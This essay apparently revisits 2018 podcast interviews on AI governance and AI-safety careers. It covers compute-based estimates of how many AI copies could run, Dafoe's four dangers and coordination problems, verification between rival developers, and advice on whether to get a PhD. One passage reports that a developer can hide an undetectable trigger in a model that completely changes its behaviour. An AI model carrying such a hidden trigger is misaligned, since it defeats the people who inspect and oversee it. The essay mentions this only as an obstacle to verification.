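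He said that training a system takes up to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer that had just trained its first human-level AI might therefore be able to run 10 million copies of it on the same machines.

The trouble is that Dafoe never said how long the single copy runs. Suppose training uses K times the computing that one copy needs for a period u, and that training lasts for a time T. The number of copies the machines can run at once is

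$$N = \frac{K u}{T}$$

Let K be 10 million and T be 30 days, roughly how long Dafoe said the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero had trained. The machines can then run about 333,000 copies if u is one day, about 14,000 if it is one hour, and about four if it is one second. They can run 10 million only if u is the full 30 days. The calculation also assumes that computers suited to training are equally good at running many copies.

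So the figure of 10 million doesn't follow from the ratio alone. But 14,000 tireless copies of a human-level researcher would still be an enormous change for one company, and Dafoe's broader point holds for any period longer than a few minutes.

### Four dangers without any new AI

Dafoe's main answer to sceptics did not depend on any of these forecasts. He asked Wiblin to imagine that AI research and chip design had stopped in 2017, while people went on collecting data, installing sensors and building more computers. He thought four extreme dangers were plausible even in that case.

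One danger was mass unemployment and inequality, as industry applied the AI it already had. Another was global oligopoly. An AI service with many customers collects more data, which improves the service and attracts more customers, and serving each extra customer costs almost nothing. Rivals then struggle to catch up, as Dafoe thought they already did with Facebook, Google and Amazon. If AI in general works this way, governments might abandon free trade to build up national champions, as they had with oil companies and aircraft makers.

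Surveillance and repression were the dangers with the most direct political consequences. Cameras and software could identify people by their faces or the way they walk, and advertising techniques could tailor propaganda to each person. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on civilians. Autonomous weapons that take orders directly, with no soldier who could refuse, would remove that protection.

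The last danger was nuclear instability. Submarines and mobile launchers deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them all. Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data might reveal most of them. Hypersonic missiles were also shortening the time leaders have to decide whether to retaliate.

The evidence on oligopoly since then is mixed. Governments have moved towards the economic nationalism Dafoe described. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. But established companies did not shut out newcomers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, became one of the leading developers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, notes that Amazon released its first open-weight model in December 2026. Anyone can download and run such a model, which makes it harder for a few companies to control access.

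None of this can test Dafoe's claim, because AI kept improving. The chip restrictions were a response to AI far more capable than anything from 2017, and any wave of unemployment now would also be caused by more capable AI. If one of the dangers failed to appear even with much better AI, that would be some evidence against his claim, but he called the dangers plausible rather than likely and gave no deadline. The thought experiment is more useful as a reason to start work on governance without first settling when superhuman AI will arrive.

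### Why AI is harder to control than nuclear technology

Governments have tried to control a dangerous technology together before. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed putting the riskiest parts of nuclear work under international control, and the United States took a version called the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan failed. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, so he thought the plan was a poor test of whether binding international control can work.

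He expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear technology for two reasons. Nuclear power was useful, but countries could prosper without it, whereas AI might transform every sector of the economy as electricity did. Inspectors of the nuclear industry also know what to watch for, because there are identifiable steps that a country would be unlikely to take unless it was considering a bomb. AI has no such clear line, because people can often repurpose a system built for one task to do harm.

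Dafoe was also wary of talk of an arms race. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the remark was widely reported. Dafoe pointed out that Putin was speaking off the cuff to Russian students about their science projects, and went on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world. But a race can start simply because one side believes the other is racing. Even a government that thinks AI has no military importance has to worry about a rival that thinks it does, and about the risks that rival may take.

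In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe divided the research he wanted into three parts. The "technical landscape" covers trends in AI, its strategic properties and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covers how companies, governments and the public will pursue their interests, and how to avoid the worst results. "AI governance", which is also the name of the whole field, here covers only what institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate, and what values those institutions should serve. The agenda consisted almost entirely of questions. Dafoe said his group had some early policy ideas but had been too busy building the field to develop them.

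### Competition and the problem of checking

Christiano was also concerned about competitive pressure, which he called, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". He said that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could develop AI as slowly as it liked, but in practice whoever goes faster tends to end up with more of the world's resources. Even without competition, he added, people would rush because they want nicer things next year, but he guessed that the problem would be about a third as large.

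Developers may therefore face a choice between the AI that works best and the AI that most reliably does what people want. One remedy is technical research to make the safe version work as well, which was the aim of Christiano's proposals. The other is an agreement that everyone will meet a certain standard of safety. He thought people's behavior, including whether they can reach such agreements, would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but was much harder to change.

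Agreements need checking, and Christiano saw no easy way to do it. If one company shows another enough to prove that it is complying, it may also give away its research. Even showing all the code running on its computers wouldn't be enough, since the visible program could be a cover for a hidden project. He described two ways forward:

- Developers keep their research separate but accept monitors whom their rivals trust, along with protections for whistleblowers. The monitors have to see enough to catch cheating without passing on everything they learn.
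- Developers accept that everything will leak and in effect build AI together. They then have to agree on how to compensate whoever was ahead.

Sharing is easy if the United States and China each think they are behind, and hard if each thinks it is ahead. Trust between colleagues doesn't help much, because a Chinese defence official has no way to know that an American researcher is honest, and so needs evidence that would convince a stranger.

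After the episode, a listener objected online that a developer that builds aligned AI may lose to one that doesn't bother, just as starting a company that makes very safe cars would do nothing about dangerous ones if nobody bought them. Some people answer that the first safe and powerful AI would win outright, but the listener noted that Christiano couldn't give this answer because he expected the first developer to have only a modest advantage.

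Christiano had already accepted much of this in his own writing, where he said that a developer cannot use uncompetitive alignment methods without global coordination. Whether a developer needs that coordination depends on how much safety work delays it. If the delay is three months and its lead is six, it can be careful alone and still stay ahead. If its lead is one month, it needs rivals to accept the same delay or regulators to impose it on everyone. Research that cut the delay from three months to two weeks would therefore make coordination much less necessary. OpenAI's charter has another partial answer, a promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to human-level AI and to help it instead. That only helps if OpenAI recognises the other project as careful, and rivals have no obligation to do the same for OpenAI.

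### Restraint in practice

By 2025 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he responded to the old saying that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force people to do anything. He said that military and economic competition "forces us through". His example was Japan, whose rulers could give up firearms and keep the outside world at a distance for some 200 years only while stronger countries left them alone. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within 15 years Japan was modernising as fast as it could.

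Dafoe went further in the same interview and called global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for a good outcome. With coordination, people could limit AI to the uses where it was safe even if they had solved only 90% of alignment, but without it, great powers might fight each other with perfectly obedient AI even if alignment were completely solved. He hoped AI might eventually help, for example if two rivals' systems jointly built a third that both sides could verify was fair. But he pointed out that a developer can hide a trigger in a model to completely change its behaviour, and that others may be unable to find it. This resembles the problem of the hidden project that Christiano described, but a trigger inside a model is even harder to inspect.

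According to AI Forecast Ledger, in November 2026 Anthropic on its own delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI then joined the call to slow down but made no concrete commitments. Earlier that month, Lifland and colleagues had asked for much more, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warned that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A pause by one company does nothing to prevent such theft, and it reduces that company's lead for as long as its rivals keep training.

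## Did people need a PhD to work on AI safety?

In 2018, very few people were doing AI safety research. Ziegler put OpenAI's safety team at about six, and Leike said that DeepMind's did not have many members yet. Leike advised people who wanted to join these teams to get a PhD in machine learning. Olsson and Ziegler, who had each left a PhD program, told listeners that getting into the field might take much less time than it seemed.

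The guests were mostly describing different jobs. A research scientist mainly chooses and frames the questions, while a research engineer builds and runs the experiments. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Leike said that laboratories usually wanted researchers to have a PhD, but research engineers did not strictly need one. Engineers had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research.

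### Leike's route

Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, took a PhD in machine learning at the Australian National University, and spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind. He recommended much the same path to others:

- Study computer science and mathematics, and choose harder courses over easier ones, even if a mathematics course seems unrelated to your plans.
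- Publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, as proof that you can do research.
- Look for a supervisor who is good at supervising. Very famous ones usually have little time for students.
- Expect the PhD to take five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe, where applicants need a master's degree first.

His main reason was that safety research was much shorter of talent than of money. DeepMind couldn't find enough people to hire who were excited about safety and had a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience. Online courses could teach the existing material, but he thought they didn't teach people how to do research. He also said that people who tried early on to be independent safety researchers tended not to succeed. He gave no figures for this, and some of them may have worked alone because nobody had hired them.

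Leike valued the skills rather than the degree. He mentioned Google Brain's one-year residency as an alternative, and said that some students left for a lab halfway through a PhD. Amodei had given Wiblin similar advice in 2017, though his own PhD was in physics and he had done no machine learning until he was about 28. His co-author Chris Olah had never been to college. Amodei warned that people without the usual education had to show even more technical ability.

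### Does learning machine learning do harm?

Some people who worried about AI were reluctant to work on ordinary machine learning because it might speed up the technology they feared. Leike thought these concerns were "overemphasized". In his view, the more common mistake was rushing into safety research before having the skills.

Christiano gave an argument in 2021 that supports him. He said that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on alignment. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people are advancing AI and 100 are working on alignment. One more person adds 0.01% to the first effort and 1% to the second. A reader objected that people who are right about AI where most of the field is wrong could each advance it far more than an ordinary researcher. If one of them contributed as much as 20 ordinary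 researchers, they would add 0.2% to the effort to advance AI, which is still less than the 1% they could add to alignment. But nobody knows how the harm of slightly faster progress compares with the benefit of slightly more alignment research.

The argument is also weaker for a student than for Christiano, who was already working on alignment. A student who follows Leike's advice contributes to ordinary machine learning first and to safety only after switching. Leike said that companies wanted to "throw money" at people with a machine-learning PhD, so some students will presumably take those jobs instead of switching.

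Working only on safety projects doesn't avoid the problem either. When someone asked Christiano how his research might turn out to be bad for the world, he said, among other things, that alignment techniques could bring dangerous AI sooner by making AI useful enough to deploy. The method that he and Leike published in 2017 later helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

The concern is more serious for people who already have the skills and work at a leading developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Leike's advice was about the years people spend training, when one person has little effect on the pace of AI, so it doesn't settle whether they should then take a job at a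 company like Anthropic.

### Six weeks instead of six years

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT and got into Stanford's PhD programme with almost no experience of machine learning. He went on leave after two weeks. He would have had a lot of catching up to do, and he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a big difference. After a couple of months off, he decided to apply for engineering jobs at OpenAI and MIRI.

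Ziegler asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson's companion guide to the episode, Ziegler and a housemate got through 20 to 30 of them, spending about two hours on each, or 40 to 60 hours in total. They spent most of their six weeks programming, taking two to ten days to reproduce each of a handful of algorithms. Both OpenAI and MIRI offered Ziegler a job.

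Olsson spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University before leaving with a master's degree. She found the work solitary and slow, and she wasn't working toward any particular result. She wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from MIT, just when the company needed software engineers. OpenAI gave her a trial project to do in her afternoons and evenings, and later hired her.

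Olsson advised people to take the smallest concrete step towards the work. A programmer might take a statistics class, or ask to use machine learning in their current job. She told people to replace the goal "learn reinforcement learning" with a task such as getting one particular algorithm to play Atari games, because then they could tell whether they had succeeded. She also suggested writing down a plan and sending it to someone who already had the job, who would probably cross out half of it.

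Olsson was not against PhDs. She compared academia to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is useful to people who arrive with a project but frustrating for those without one. Ziegler agreed, and said he was much better prepared for a PhD after working at OpenAI than when he had started one.

### Who could copy them?

In their interview with Wiblin and Harris, Olsson guessed that most software developers could make a similar move if they had the time and money to retrain. Ziegler was more cautious, saying that few people had tried it, that he expected it to take most developers longer, and that his own knowledge was still shaky after six weeks. The episode's introduction goes further than he did, stating that both guests expected others to be able to repeat his path.

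Ziegler had an MIT degree, research experience in another area of computer science, and a place at Stanford. He could afford months without a salary, had a housemate to work with, and got his reading list from the person who led the team he wanted to join. Olsson stressed luck and said OpenAI would not have been hiring so quickly if she had left her PhD in a different year. Listeners can't learn from either story how many people with similar backgrounds tried and failed, though Ziegler did mention a couple of good software engineers who had trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too painful to continue.

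Ziegler also did more preparation than "six weeks" suggests. At 40 hours a week, it would come to 240 hours, and in some weeks he worked 12 hours a day. 80,000 Hours recommends at least 200 hours of focused practice for someone who already knows the basics. Someone with a full-time job and ten spare hours a week would need about five months to reach 200.

### What does reproducing a paper test?

Leike said he agreed with Amodei on almost everything, but they differed on how people could find out whether research suited them. Amodei told them to pick a model from a recent paper and get it working quickly. He thought this would be more than half of the job, and that anyone who hated it would not enjoy AI research. Leike put more weight on whether people thought about unanswered questions in their spare time and could explain new ideas clearly. At DeepMind, he said, research engineers did much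 of the implementation, which freed scientists to think about the questions.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the two laboratories divided the work. Ziegler estimated that on OpenAI's safety team, about 75% of a researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. If he was right, Amodei's test suited both jobs there, though it didn't cover the work that only researchers did.

The test was also slow. Ziegler and his housemate usually needed about two days to get the basics of a paper working, and after more than a week they still hadn't quite matched published performance. They once lost a week because a standard software function silently failed to pass on the signal that the network needed to learn. Another time, their scores were low mainly because they had prepared the game's images slightly differently from OpenAI's version. Papers often leave out such details, so Olsson preferred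 to read working code line by line. A failed weekend attempt is therefore poor evidence that someone is unsuited to the work.

They also disagreed about how much to learn in advance. Leike wanted students to build a broad base in mathematics, while Ziegler started coding and learned the mathematics as he needed it. Ziegler found he used only a small part of statistics and linear algebra from day to day, but he later told Olsson that he wished he had spent a little more time on the fundamentals. Leike's approach makes more sense for an undergraduate with several years to spare than for a programmer living on savings.

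### Working outside a safety team

Wiblin asked whether it was useful for someone who cared about safety to work in an ordinary role at an AI company. Ziegler thought it helped if people throughout a company took safety seriously, but that working on it directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson replied that being part of an organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". A plan might be to take the job for good mentorship, or to become an expert in how organisations make safe decisions and then rise to a position of power.

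She also warned people not to search only for teams with "safety" in their name. Google Brain had no such team, but its researchers worked on robustness, interpretability, and learning from human feedback. She thought people underrated neural network verification, which means proving that a network will behave in a certain way.

### Dafoe's advice to social scientists

AI governance was even newer, and Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that nobody yet knew exactly how to build a career in it. He advised newcomers to read widely, find an open question that suited their strengths, check that others thought it was useful, and start work, rather than hunt for the single most important problem.

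Few professors studied advanced AI, but Dafoe thought many would supervise a student who described it in terms their discipline already used. A political science student could present it as a case of governing dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), or compare it with earlier attempts at international cooperation. An economics student could study unemployment. Dafoe thought even people from less relevant backgrounds could retrain within a year.

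Dafoe was interested in AI as an undergraduate but wrote his PhD on war and peace between great powers and planned to return to AI once he had tenure. For years he reassured friends that there was still time because computers were bad at Go. After DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he decided not to wait and contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute.

AI companies now hire some people to work on questions like these. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

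### Where the guests went next

| Guest | PhD | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Machine learning | OpenAI, then Anthropic from 2024 |
| Dafoe | Political science | Google DeepMind |
| Christiano | Learning theory, 2017 | Alignment Research Center, then the US government's AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Olsson | Left after three years | Anthropic |
| Ziegler | Left after two weeks | Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, then Anthropic |

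According to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety, Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Leike then led OpenAI's work on aligning its current models.

Moving between the two jobs turned out to be easy. Ziegler said in 2018 that he hoped to develop his own research ideas, and by the following year he was first author of OpenAI's paper on training language models from human preferences. But the five careers are not independent tests of the advice, because Leike, Olsson and Ziegler all ended up at Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded and runs, and Amodei had led the team that first hired Ziegler.

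### Now that AI writes the code

Olsson divided the skills needed for this work into ordinary software engineering, implementing machine-learning algorithms, choosing research directions, and theory. Ziegler's six weeks trained him mainly in implementation. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so implementation has probably lost the most value since 2018. In a February 2022 update to the guide, 80,000 Hours said that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than before, but AI could not yet do much of their work.

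Reproducing a paper is also weaker evidence of ability when an applicant can ask an AI to do it, though it may still be a good way to learn. Machine-learning code often gives the wrong result without an error message, and someone has to notice. Olsson's habits still apply, such as checking whether a network can at least memorise its training examples, or turning a setting up to an absurd level to see whether it does anything at all. Leike's signs of a good researcher, critical thinking and ideas of one's own, depend less on who writes the code.

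The length of a PhD is a bigger problem now than it was in 2018. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2033. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the degree will come too late for the purpose Leike had in mind, though people with research training will still be needed if such AI arrives a decade later than they expected. Shorter options have appeared since 2018, such as MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. A student can also leave a PhD early if a laboratory makes an offer, and Leike noted that American universities often award a master's degree after about two years.
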